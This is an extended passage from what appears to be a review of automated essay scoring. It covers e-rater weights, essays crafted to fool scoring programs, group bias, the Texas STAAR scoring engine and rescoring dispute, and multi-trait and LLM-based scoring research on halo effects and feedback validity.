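Attali and Burstein tried to make the features relatively independent of essay length, but length can still affect them. A flawless 150-word essay has an adjusted grammar-error rate of 1/150, the same as a 450-word essay with two grammar errors (3/450). Organization measures the number of elements in an essay, and development measures their average length. Their product is roughly the word count, so together they contain much of the same information, at least until an essay has all the elements in the model. These two features generally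 had the largest weights. The two topic measures together had 15% of the weight on average.

### Weights that experts would choose

A developer can also ask experts how much each feature should count. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, did this with a version of e-rater that had 12 features, including essay length. Two committees of five teachers, state education officials and academics divided 100 points among five dimensions of writing. The table compares the committees' first choices for an informative essay by eighth-graders with the weights e-rater used. The committees made these choices before they saw which features represented each dimension.

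| Dimension | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 | 16 | 43 |
| Organization and development | 37 | 36 | 14 |
| Topic vocabulary | 28 | 35 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11 | 4 | 30 |

Regression on readers' scores produced all of e-rater's weights except the weight of 30 for length. The developers set that one by hand to keep length from having too much influence, so an unrestricted regression might have given length more weight.

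The committees' weights were close to each other and far from e-rater's. That doesn't show that readers in practice care three times as much about grammar as experts think they should, because a program may measure grammar better than organization, and regression will then rely more on grammar. The length feature may also take weight that would otherwise go to organization. In Attali and Burstein's version, which has no separate length feature, organization and development move from a distant third to first. The essays and the exact features differ between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

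The experts then saw how e-rater measured each dimension and revised their weights. The first committee, which also saw the fitted weights, moved toward them and raised the weight for length from 11 to 19. The second committee, which didn't see the fitted weights, cut the weight for length to 2 and raised the weight for topic vocabulary to 40. Its members' weights for organization and development ranged from 0 to 50.

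Scores from the second committee's weights were lower on average than readers' scores and matched them exactly much less often. They also correlated less between a student's two essays than readers' scores did. This lower correlation counts against the experts' weights whether or not the readers were right. Giving more weight to the qualities experts value doesn't help much if the features measure those qualities badly. Bennett and Ben-Simon recommended that experts start from the fitted weights and adjust them only somewhat.

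### Comparing scores with other writing

Powers and colleagues compared how strongly e-rater's scores and human readers' scores correlated with evidence from outside the test. About 900 prospective graduate students wrote two essays for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. They also reported their grades and accomplishments and supplied writing from their college courses, which was graded by trained readers. The table shows some of these correlations.

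| Outside evidence | One reader | Two readers | e-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course writing, graded by trained readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Writers' comparison of themselves with peers | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Professors' grades for the course writing | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Accomplishments, such as publications | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

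All the correlations are modest, partly because the outside evidence is unreliable. In most rows, e-rater does worse than one reader and clearly worse than two. The first row probably favors human readers a little, since trained readers also graded the course writing and may share tastes with the GRE readers. The same order still holds for professors' grades and grades in writing courses, but with smaller gaps.

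The combined scores give mixed support to the common claim that a program makes a useful second rater. Adding e-rater to one reader raised the correlation with grades in writing courses from .29 to .33, nearly as much as adding a second person did. Adding e-rater raised the correlation with the graded course writing from .31 to .33, while adding a second person raised it to .38. Adding e-rater to two readers lowered that correlation from .38 to .36.

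The e-rater scores correlated at .74 with the readers' scores, which correlated at .38 with course writing. If e-rater predicted course writing only through what it shared with the readers, the expected correlation would be .74 × .38, or .28. The actual correlation was .24, so the part of e-rater's score that it didn't share with the readers seems to have added nothing to the prediction.

Powers and colleagues had fewer essays per question than e-rater normally needed for training, and they tested the first version of the program. Computers have done better in other studies. Powers and colleagues also describe a 1997 study in which scores from a program that compares the meaning of texts correlated at .81 with a short-answer test of what students knew about their essay topic, while human raters' scores correlated at .70. A program that measures content well can evidently judge students' knowledge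 of a topic better than human raters can.

Attali and Burstein's best evidence comes from almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who each wrote two essays on different questions. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at .59, about the same as the average of two readers' scores (.58) and higher than a single reader's scores in six of the seven grades. After correction for unreliability, e-rater's and readers' scores correlated almost perfectly. This is much stronger evidence than agreement on one essay, and it suggests that e-rater and human readers would rank students in nearly the same order if each student wrote many essays.

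But a program that only counts words might do well on the same test, since students who write long essays one week probably write long ones the next. The result also comes from students who had no particular reason to tailor their essays to the scoring system.

### Essays written to fool the program

When Attali and Burstein wrote their paper, only one published study had directly addressed the defensive objection. In 2001, Powers and several colleagues invited writers to write GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The writers were better at getting scores that were too high. E-rater gave the top score to an essay that repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times.

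Les Perelman took this further in 2014. With students from MIT and Harvard, he built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language generator (BABEL), which writes grammatical but meaningless essays from up to three keywords. The essays have long sentences, rare words and paragraphs that open with the right connecting phrases. Commercial programs, including e-rater, gave them high scores. This is a clear example of construct underrepresentation, because a program that measured whether an essay made sense would have given these essays the lowest scores.

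The usual reply is that real students don't write like BABEL and that a program can send odd essays to a person. Both points are partly right. By 2006 e-rater had filters that flagged anomalous essays and blocked them from being scored, and ETS researchers later built a detector for BABEL's output. The Texas engine gives a zero to an essay that mainly repeats itself or copies at least 80% of its text from the test, and it sends essays with unfamiliar vocabulary to human scorers.

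A filter catches the tricks its designers thought of but misses mild ones. A student who learns to write exactly three main points, give each some support and replace "use" with "utilize" won't be flagged, and her e-rater score may rise even though her argument hasn't improved. Powers and colleagues noted that using one scoring model for many questions could make a test easier to coach for, though they thought the consistency might be worth it.

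Human readers also reward length and formulaic writing, and students can coach themselves to write for them too. But a reader who sees the same paragraph for the third time will notice. A program trained to copy readers' habits picks up their preference for long essays without the judgment that limits it.

### Differences between groups of writers

A program can match readers on average and still score some groups too high and others too low. Suppose it scores 80% of writers 0.05 points too high and the other 20% 0.2 points too low. The errors cancel, so the overall averages match exactly. This can happen whenever a prox (a measurable feature that stands in for quality) correlates with quality differently in different groups. If one group's teachers drill the five-paragraph essay, e-rater will score the organization of that group's essays higher than readers would.

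In 2012 ETS researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali reported that, compared with human readers, e-rater tended to give higher scores to essays from mainland China and gave lower scores to African American test takers on some GRE essays. Correlations for the whole population don't show these gaps, which is why testing programs now check groups separately.

In spring 2024, Texas compared computer and human scores for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families and students still learning English. On both essay traits, no group's average computer score differed from its average human score by more than 0.04 standard deviations, and the state's limit was 0.15. That is good evidence that the engine adds little bias against these groups. The comparison can't show whether the human scores are fair, because it only measures how closely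 the computer matches them.

When developers train a large language model on overall scores, there is no list of ten features to inspect, so it is harder to see whether the model relies on length. The model that fell from .76 on ASAP to .40 on ICLE++, where most essays were of similar length, may have done so. A model that scores from a written rubric, without training on human scores, does not learn proxies from those scores, but it may have learned others in its earlier training.

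In 2025 Kaixun Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a public collection of more than 25,000 student essays. The model could partly infer a writer's first language from an essay, and it made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when it had correctly identified them as non-native. It may have treated these writers differently, or essays that are recognizably by non-native speakers may be harder to score. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is well behind current models. Developers can test newer ones by padding essays, shuffling their paragraphs or adding spelling errors, and checking which scores change.

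### Texas in 2026

Texans have argued about computer scoring since December 2023, when the state began using an automated engine to score written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) calls the scoring "holistic", but the essay rubric has two traits. An essay can earn up to 3 points for the development and organization of ideas and up to 2 for language conventions. The total is a composite that adds two readers' scores, for a maximum of 10 points. An essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions, even if the student spells well.

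For each trait, the engine uses one model to predict the first reader's scores and another to predict the second reader's, then combines the predictions into a total. Most of the training data for the final models came from essays on which the two readers had agreed, so the engine learned mainly from the clearer cases.

The engine scores every answer first. People then rescore a random sample of about 10%, along with answers that look unusual or on which the engine has low confidence, and the human score replaces the engine's. In spring 2024 the engine alone gave about 72% of the 9.7 million scores on the reading tests. The low-confidence essays were also harder for people to score consistently. Two readers gave the same score for ideas to an average of 54% of them, compared with 64% of the random sample.

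The first complaints were about the number of zeros. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly eight in ten written responses on the English II exam got zero in the first computer-scored round that fall, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when only people scored. State officials replied that many students who take the fall test are retaking it after failing. The spring 2024 results partly support the officials, because the engine's average scores on the English II essay were slightly higher than human scorers' averages, but those results came from a different test with different students.

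In 2026 the argument shifted to rescoring, which districts can request for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 64,489 requests on the spring reading tests, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. Computers had given 58% of the original scores and people the rest. People did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. If all the increases came from these requests, about one request in five led to a higher score.

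Computers score far more than 58% of the answers, so the 58% is not in itself evidence against the engine. If their share in 2026 was still about 72%, answers that people had scored were nearly twice as likely to be raised as answers that only the computer had scored. This doesn't show that the computer is more accurate, because people get the borderline and unusual answers, where a second opinion is likely to differ. Districts also choose which answers to send for rescoring, and the fee gives them a reason to pick ones they expect to go up.

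The state's defense has a similar weakness. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of the written responses on the reading tests. Most of the other responses were never rescored, so this isn't an error rate. The agency also estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and take four to five times as many scorers. That is a good reason to use the engine, but it isn't evidence that the engine is accurate.

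Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that a separate correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students credit on questions that ask for a typed word, number or phrase. The engine doesn't score those questions, so the correction is not evidence about the engine either way.

Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored some essays without a request, when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, will require this kind of rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year. This has human scorers recheck the essays where one point matters most. But it covers only students just below a cutoff, so a student who cleared the cutoff because of a generous score keeps the result, and random errors will tend to push pass rates up.

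The 2024 random sample is better evidence about the engine than the appeals, because its essays weren't chosen for having doubtful scores. On the 6-point total for ideas, the engine's score differed from the human score by at least two points on about one essay in ten. A second pair of human readers would also have disagreed with the first pair on some of those essays, but Texas hasn't published how often. Texas could compare the two error rates directly by having people rescore a few thousand randomly chosen essays, half originally scored by the engine and half by people, without seeing the first scores.

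## Automated scoring of separate traits

The Texas engine gives each essay one score for ideas and another for conventions, and some research systems now give more than ten. Training a model on separate trait scores instead of one overall score might show students which part of their writing is weak. Shortcuts such as word count might also help the model less, because it has to score argument separately from spelling. Both benefits depend on the human trait scores in the training data differing from one another, and on the model learning what makes them differ.

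### Subscores from e-rater

Attali (2011), in *Automated Subscores for TOEFL iBT Independent Essays*, explored three subscores based on e-rater's features: word choice, grammatical conventions within a sentence, and fluency. The features fell into much the same three groups whatever the test takers' first language. To find out whether the subscores were worth reporting, he compared the scores of people who had taken TOEFL more than once. The subscores had added value because they predicted the same subscores on a person's other test better than the total e-rater score did.

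Attali's result suggests that some of the unevenness in TOEFL profiles comes from the writer. Lee and colleagues couldn't check this because they had only one essay per person. But Attali compared e-rater scores with other e-rater scores, and a program that counts errors the same way each time can produce a stable profile even if human readers would judge the writing differently. None of the three subscores measures the quality of an argument.

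### The traits in ASAP++

Most multi-trait systems are trained on the ASAP++ dataset, which added trait scores to the six ASAP essay sets that had none. Letters to a newspaper have scores for content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. Short answers about a text have scores for content, prompt adherence, language and narrativity.

Li and Ng object that the "content" trait in ASAP++ is too coarse because, for persuasive essays, it combines what they score separately in ICLE++ as thesis clarity, persuasiveness, development and coherence. No content score in the ASAP++ rubric fits an essay that develops its ideas well and connects them sensibly but has an unclear thesis and an unpersuasive argument. Li and Ng acknowledge that Mathias and Bhattacharyya created ASAP++ to provide data for building multi-trait models, not to give students feedback.

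### How multi-trait models work

The simplest design has a shared encoder and one output for each trait:

1. The encoder, a neural network such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of text, turns the essay into a long list of numbers, *h*.
2. For each trait *j*, a separate output layer computes a score, *ŝ*<sub>j</sub> = *w*<sub>j</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>j</sub>, where *w*<sub>j</sub> is that trait's own set of weights and *b*<sub>j</sub> is a constant.
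3. Training adds up the squared errors for all the traits and adjusts the weights and the encoder to reduce the sum.

Because every trait trains the same encoder, what the model learns from organization scores can help it score coherence, which is useful when there are only a few hundred essays. But *h* may end up recording mostly general quality, since that lowers the error on every trait at once, and the predicted trait scores then rise and fall together. A variant by Rahul Kumar and colleagues (2022) predicts the trait scores first and uses them to predict the overall score.

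In 2024 Heejin Do and two colleagues published ArTS, a language model that writes the scores out as text in a fixed order, such as "word choice 4, conventions 3". It writes each score after reading the essay and the scores it has already written:

*P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> | essay) = *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub> | essay) × *P*(*s*<sub>2</sub> | essay, *s*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*s*<sub>3</sub> | essay, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>)

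The model can learn that essays with fluent sentences usually have good word choice too. The overall score comes last, so it can draw on all the others. But a wrong early score can skew the later ones, much as a human reader's first impression can.

Ordinary training suits this design badly because it only raises the probability of the exact text in the training data. If the human score is 4, it treats a 5 as just as wrong as a 1. Do's team therefore added reinforcement learning in a system called SaMRL. The model produces scores, a program computes a reward from them, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward combines quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with a penalty for squared error, so it penalizes small errors less than large ones. Because QWK is defined over a set of scores, the program has to compute it over several at a time.

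Gains on ASAP and ASAP++ have been steady but small. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a separate neural network for each trait reaches a QWK of .656, averaged across the overall score and ten traits. ArTS reaches .702 and SaMRL .705.

### Credit for each trait

Wang and colleagues' system, TAPO (May 2026), changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In the standard method, the model scores the same essay several times, and every part of an attempt gets the same credit. Suppose the human scores are 4 for content, 3 for organization and 2 for conventions, and the model makes four attempts.

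| Attempt | Content | Organization | Conventions | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average total error is 1.75, so attempt 1 is slightly worse than average, and the standard method makes all three of attempt 1's scores less likely, including the two correct ones. TAPO also compares the attempts trait by trait. Attempt 1 did better than average on content and organization and worst of all on conventions, so TAPO reduces the penalty on its two correct scores and increases the penalty on the wrong one. TAPO's input to the model includes the essay question and a short description of each trait, while ArTS included only a question number and trait names.

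With the same starting model, average QWK was .709 after ordinary training, .718 after standard reinforcement learning and .726 with TAPO. Most of the gain didn't come from TAPO's trait-level credit. Removing it lowered the average by only .005 and raised the QWK for the overall score from .777 to .784. Removing the question and the trait descriptions lowered the average by .010. A version that learned to score one trait at a time came within .004 of TAPO on a related average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Writing all the scores together is convenient, but Wang and colleagues' results don't show that it makes them more accurate.

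### Feedback before the score

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, have the model write feedback first and then the scores. Their system, HiFTS, learns this in three steps:

1. A stronger model, Gemini 3, reads each training essay with its rubric and human scores, and writes feedback that goes from the whole essay down to single traits.
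2. A smaller model learns to write that feedback, followed by the human scores.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the smaller model for QWK, for low squared error and for feedback that resembles Gemini's.

Yang and colleagues tested HiFTS on ASAP++ and on 951 essays by Chinese primary-school pupils, for which two experts had scored 34 traits. In a version without reinforcement learning, having the model write feedback before scoring raised QWK on the Chinese essays from .43 to .53 for the overall score and from .19 to .39 for the traits. The best full system reached .68 and .45. ArTS reached .26 and .15 on these essays, so its good results on ASAP++ again did not carry over. On ASAP++, the best HiFTS system averaged .711 on the traits, compared with .695 for ArTS.

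The two experts agreed at only .57 on the overall score. The test set of about 95 essays contained only those to which both experts had given the same overall score, so the low figure doesn't mean the system is better than a person.

HiFTS also uses a BERT model to predict the essay's overall quality, and puts that score in the main model's prompt. Yang and colleagues did this to keep the trait scores consistent with the overall one. In one version of the system, the average trait QWK was .420 without the overall score, .439 with it, and .298 with a random number in its place. The trait scores evidently follow the overall number to some extent, even when it's meaningless. In a human reader this would be a halo effect, and here the designers built it in because it raises agreement.

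### Ten traits on ICLE++

Li and Ng's corpus of persuasive essays is a harder test because essay length is a weak predictor of scores there. They trained three models on essays about the same questions as the test essays, and a fourth, PMAES, on essays about other questions. The table compares the models with the two human readers, who agreed with each other far more closely than any model agreed with the final human scores.

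| Trait | QWK between readers | QWK of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis clarity | .69 | .04 to .09 |
| Organization | .71 | .06 to .14 |
| Coherence | .66 | .13 to .16 |
| Prompt adherence | .67 | .08 to .19 |
| Persuasiveness | .71 | .08 to .20 |
| Development | .67 | .21 to .24 |
| Cohesion | .72 | .14 to .28 |
| Vocabulary | .71 | .23 to .32 |
| Technical quality | .70 | .21 to .35 |
| Sentence structure | .69 | .14 to .40 |

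The models did best on traits that depend on countable features of the text, such as complex sentences and spelling errors. They did badly on persuasiveness, which has the largest weight in predicting the readers' overall scores, and none of them scored thesis clarity much better than guessing. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so newer ones may do better.

Predicting traits alongside the overall score had mixed effects on its accuracy. On ICLE++, it lowered the QWK of Masaki Uto's model from .40 to .28 in both versions that Li and Ng tried, but raised Kumar's from .31 to .34. It also raised the QWK of PMAES, which was scoring essays on questions it hadn't seen, from .25 to .28. On ASAP, adding traits never changed the result by more than about .01. Li and Ng suggest that poor trait predictions explain the losses on ICLE++.

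A simple model given only the human trait scores, not the essay, reached a QWK of .82 for the overall score on ICLE++. It did slightly better, at .83 to .88, on ASAP and on unfamiliar questions, so the hard part is judging the traits from the text.

The best evidence on why trait scores match overall scores comes from the six ASAP essay sets that received trait scores years after their overall scores. Unless the new raters could see the old scores, the match can't be explained by one reader's overall impression of an essay influencing the trait scores they gave it.

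### Language models with a rubric

A user can also give a language model an essay and a rubric and ask for scores, with no training on scored essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models this way on three corpora. They tried a short prompt that gave only the scale and any trait names, and a long one that gave the full rubric. The table gives the QWK of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B.

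| Corpus | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | .53 | .60 |
| DREsS | Three traits | .41 | .39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | .32 | .24 |

The full rubric helped with overall scoring but usually hurt trait scoring. The models agreed with people less on traits than on overall scores, but the three corpora also have different writers, raters and scales, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the traits themselves. The models also scored traits such as grammar and conventions lower than people did. This bias was consistent enough that a user could measure it with a small set of human-scored essays and add the difference back to the models' scores.

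Models differ in harshness far more than trained human raters do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. Every model's totals correlated with the human totals between .47 and .56, but the models' average totals differed by up to 219 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. A school that changed models between autumn and spring could easily mistake such a drop for a decline in its students' writing.

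Trait scores also depend on how the user asks for them. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models scored essays by graduate students writing in a second language, and their scores were typically within one point of human scores on a ten-point scale. They agreed most closely with people when each trait had its own question.

### When the overall score is the best trait score

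In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, that 80 raters had scored overall and on ten traits. They pooled the scores of the 12 most consistent raters as a reference. When they asked GPT-4.1 to score each essay's complexity, its scores correlated with the reference complexity scores at .848. When they asked it for an overall score instead, the correlation with the same complexity scores was .927. For the writer's willingness to communicate, the two correlations were .340 and .910.

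The reference scores for complexity and overall quality correlated at .993. A system can therefore appear excellent on every trait by assigning the same overall score to all ten. Correlation with human trait scores can't reveal this, and Bannò and colleagues expect that quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can't either.

Their alternative is to compare each trait score with the essay's own average. They put all the traits on a common scale and mark a trait as a weakness if it falls unusually far below that average. They then check whether a rater, human or machine, finds the same weaknesses. The measure gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every weakness. Random guessing would score about 12 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 and a single human rater averaged 31.4.

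On strengths, the human averaged 34.6, GPT-4.1 32.0 and Llama 3.1 70B 35.6. Bannò and colleagues concluded from the human's lead over GPT-4.1 that people are better at spotting strengths, but the result depends on the model. The comparison also favors the human slightly, since the single rater was one of the 12 who set the reference. Two human raters together scored higher than all the models. All these scores are low, so a student has good reason not to rely on any one rater's opinion of her relative weaknesses.

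### Do language models show halo?

Sunkavalli measured halo with the standard rating model that Jin and Chiu started from, which predicts each score from the essay, the rater and the trait. If a rater scores an essay above the prediction on one trait and also tends to do so on the others, the rater's general impression of the essay has probably influenced the trait scores.

Whether the models or the human raters showed more halo depended on the comparison. In Sunkavalli's preregistered analysis, this leftover correlation averaged .26 for the 12 models on the Brazilian essays and .15 for trained human raters on ASAP essays, but the essays and traits differed. When 11 of the models scored the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, the human raters showed more halo. The models' median was .19 on one set and .37 on the other, while the two human raters had .36 and .47 on the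 first set and .53 and .59 on the second.

The second analysis also has a problem, because it estimated each essay's quality from the scores of 11 models and two people. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the models' scores. If a person rates an essay higher overall than the models do, that person's scores will be above the prediction on every trait, and the method will count that as halo. This probably explains why the same human raters had correlations of only .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them without the models. He regards the question as unresolved.

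It looks more certain that asking for each competency in a separate call reduces halo. On the same essays, this cut the median halo of six cheaper models from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved. Having people read an essay separately for each trait is expensive, but a model can read it five times for very little money.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for halo in the internal computations of 25 open models. They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model write copies that were worse on one trait only, such as grammar. For each trait, they averaged the difference between a scoring model's internal states on the good answers and on the worse copies to get a "direction". In the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different traits were partly distinct, so the models represented some difference between traits such as grammar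 and the relevance of an argument.

Huang and colleagues then added these directions to a model's internal state while it scored the worse copies. Adding the grammar direction to a copy with damaged grammar raised its score, but adding the vocabulary direction raised it nearly as much. Averaged over all the traits, the matching direction raised scores by 0.007 points more than the others, less than 2% of the effect. This small difference alone doesn't prove much, because a model that judged each trait separately and added up the results might also respond to any added direction. But when they removed the component all the directions had in common, what remained no longer raised the score, so the models seem to have one general direction for quality.

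These models were small and had not been trained as assistants. Only seven of them produced scores that correlated with the human scores at .6 or more, but the pattern held in those seven. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the models fail to separate traits that human raters separate or reproduce the halo effect in human scoring, because the essays they used had only overall human scores.

### Does the feedback explain the score?

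Students may trust a score more if it comes with written reasons, but a language model can write plausible reasons for almost any score. Those reasons are a valid explanation only if they describe what determined the score.

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested automated scoring by altering essays and comparing the scores. They added spelling errors, shuffled the sentences or had GPT-4 rewrite the essay in simpler or grander language. Models based on BERT, which they had trained on human scores, reacted strongly to errors but barely to shuffled sentences. Those models still agreed with human scores better than language models without that training did. GPT-4, given a few sample essays, lowered its scores for every kind of damage, but shuffling all of an essay's sentences lowered the score by only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

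Next, GPT-4 wrote feedback on the original and altered essays, and three annotators judged from the feedback alone whether it revealed the change. The feedback revealed the change for every essay in grander language, 80% of those with scrambled word order and 68% of those with added spelling errors, but only 20% of those with all their sentences shuffled. Each figure rests on about 25 essays. The learners' original essays were already poorly organized, and GPT-4 gave much the same advice about organization on the original and shuffled versions, so a student couldn't tell whether that advice was about her essay. GPT-4 also scored each essay before writing the feedback, so the feedback can't have influenced the score.

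Having the model write its feedback first, as HiFTS does, at least lets the feedback affect the score. But HiFTS was trained on feedback that Gemini wrote after being given the human scores, so it learned to imitate justifications of known scores. A direct test would be to edit the feedback, for example by changing "weak transitions" to "smooth transitions", and see whether only the transitions score changes.

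Other checks on feedback are easier to pass. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) point out in *FeedEval* that researchers often train scoring systems on unchecked machine-written feedback, and they built a filter for it. One of the filter's three criteria is validity, meaning that the feedback accurately diagnoses the essay in the rubric's terms. But the program that judges validity is given only the feedback and the rubric's description of the essay's score, not the essay itself. If a long, rambling essay got a high score for organization, feedback praising its clear structure would count as valid. The specificity check does use the essay, but to assess how much of it the feedback quotes, not whether the quotations support the judgment.

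Language models are also questionable judges of feedback. In *MAGIC* (2025), two people and OpenAI's o4-mini compared 12 pairs of comments, each with one written by a person and one by a model. The people and o4-mini agreed only slightly, and o4-mini tended to favor the model-written comments. Yang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning had improved HiFTS's feedback, based on DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments. Both sets of comments came from models, which avoids that bias, but no teacher or student compared them.

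### Can a model improve on the scores it learned from?

A system trained on trait scores learns from readers whose general impressions have pulled those scores together, which is known as the halo effect. Some of this effect is specific to one reader's experience of one essay, such as happening to enjoy it or being tired when reading it. If many readers scored the training essays, who read an essay and in what mood can't be inferred from its text, so a model can't learn these impressions and they average out like other noise.

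In the experiment with specialist raters, the extra similarity between traits appeared only when the same person gave both scores, which suggests that much of it comes from tastes particular to each reader. Those tastes should mostly average out in a model trained on many readers who each scored all the traits. Its trait scores could then be almost as distinct as the specialists' and more distinct than those of any reader it learned from. With only a few readers, as in ICLE++, each reader's consistent tastes make up a large share of the data and won't average out as well.

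Halo that readers share differs because it comes from features of the text, which a model can detect. The model can learn to mark down an argument for bad spelling, as the trainee teachers did, and training it on more data from similar readers would only make it reproduce that penalty more precisely.

A developer could reduce the effect of spelling on a model's argument scores by adding copies of the training essays with planted spelling errors and giving each copy the original's argument score. But the model would probably get a lower QWK for argument on an ordinary benchmark, where the human scores still fall when the spelling is bad, and a developer who chose systems by QWK would reject the better one. A fair test would score each essay with and without the errors and check that only the spelling score changes.
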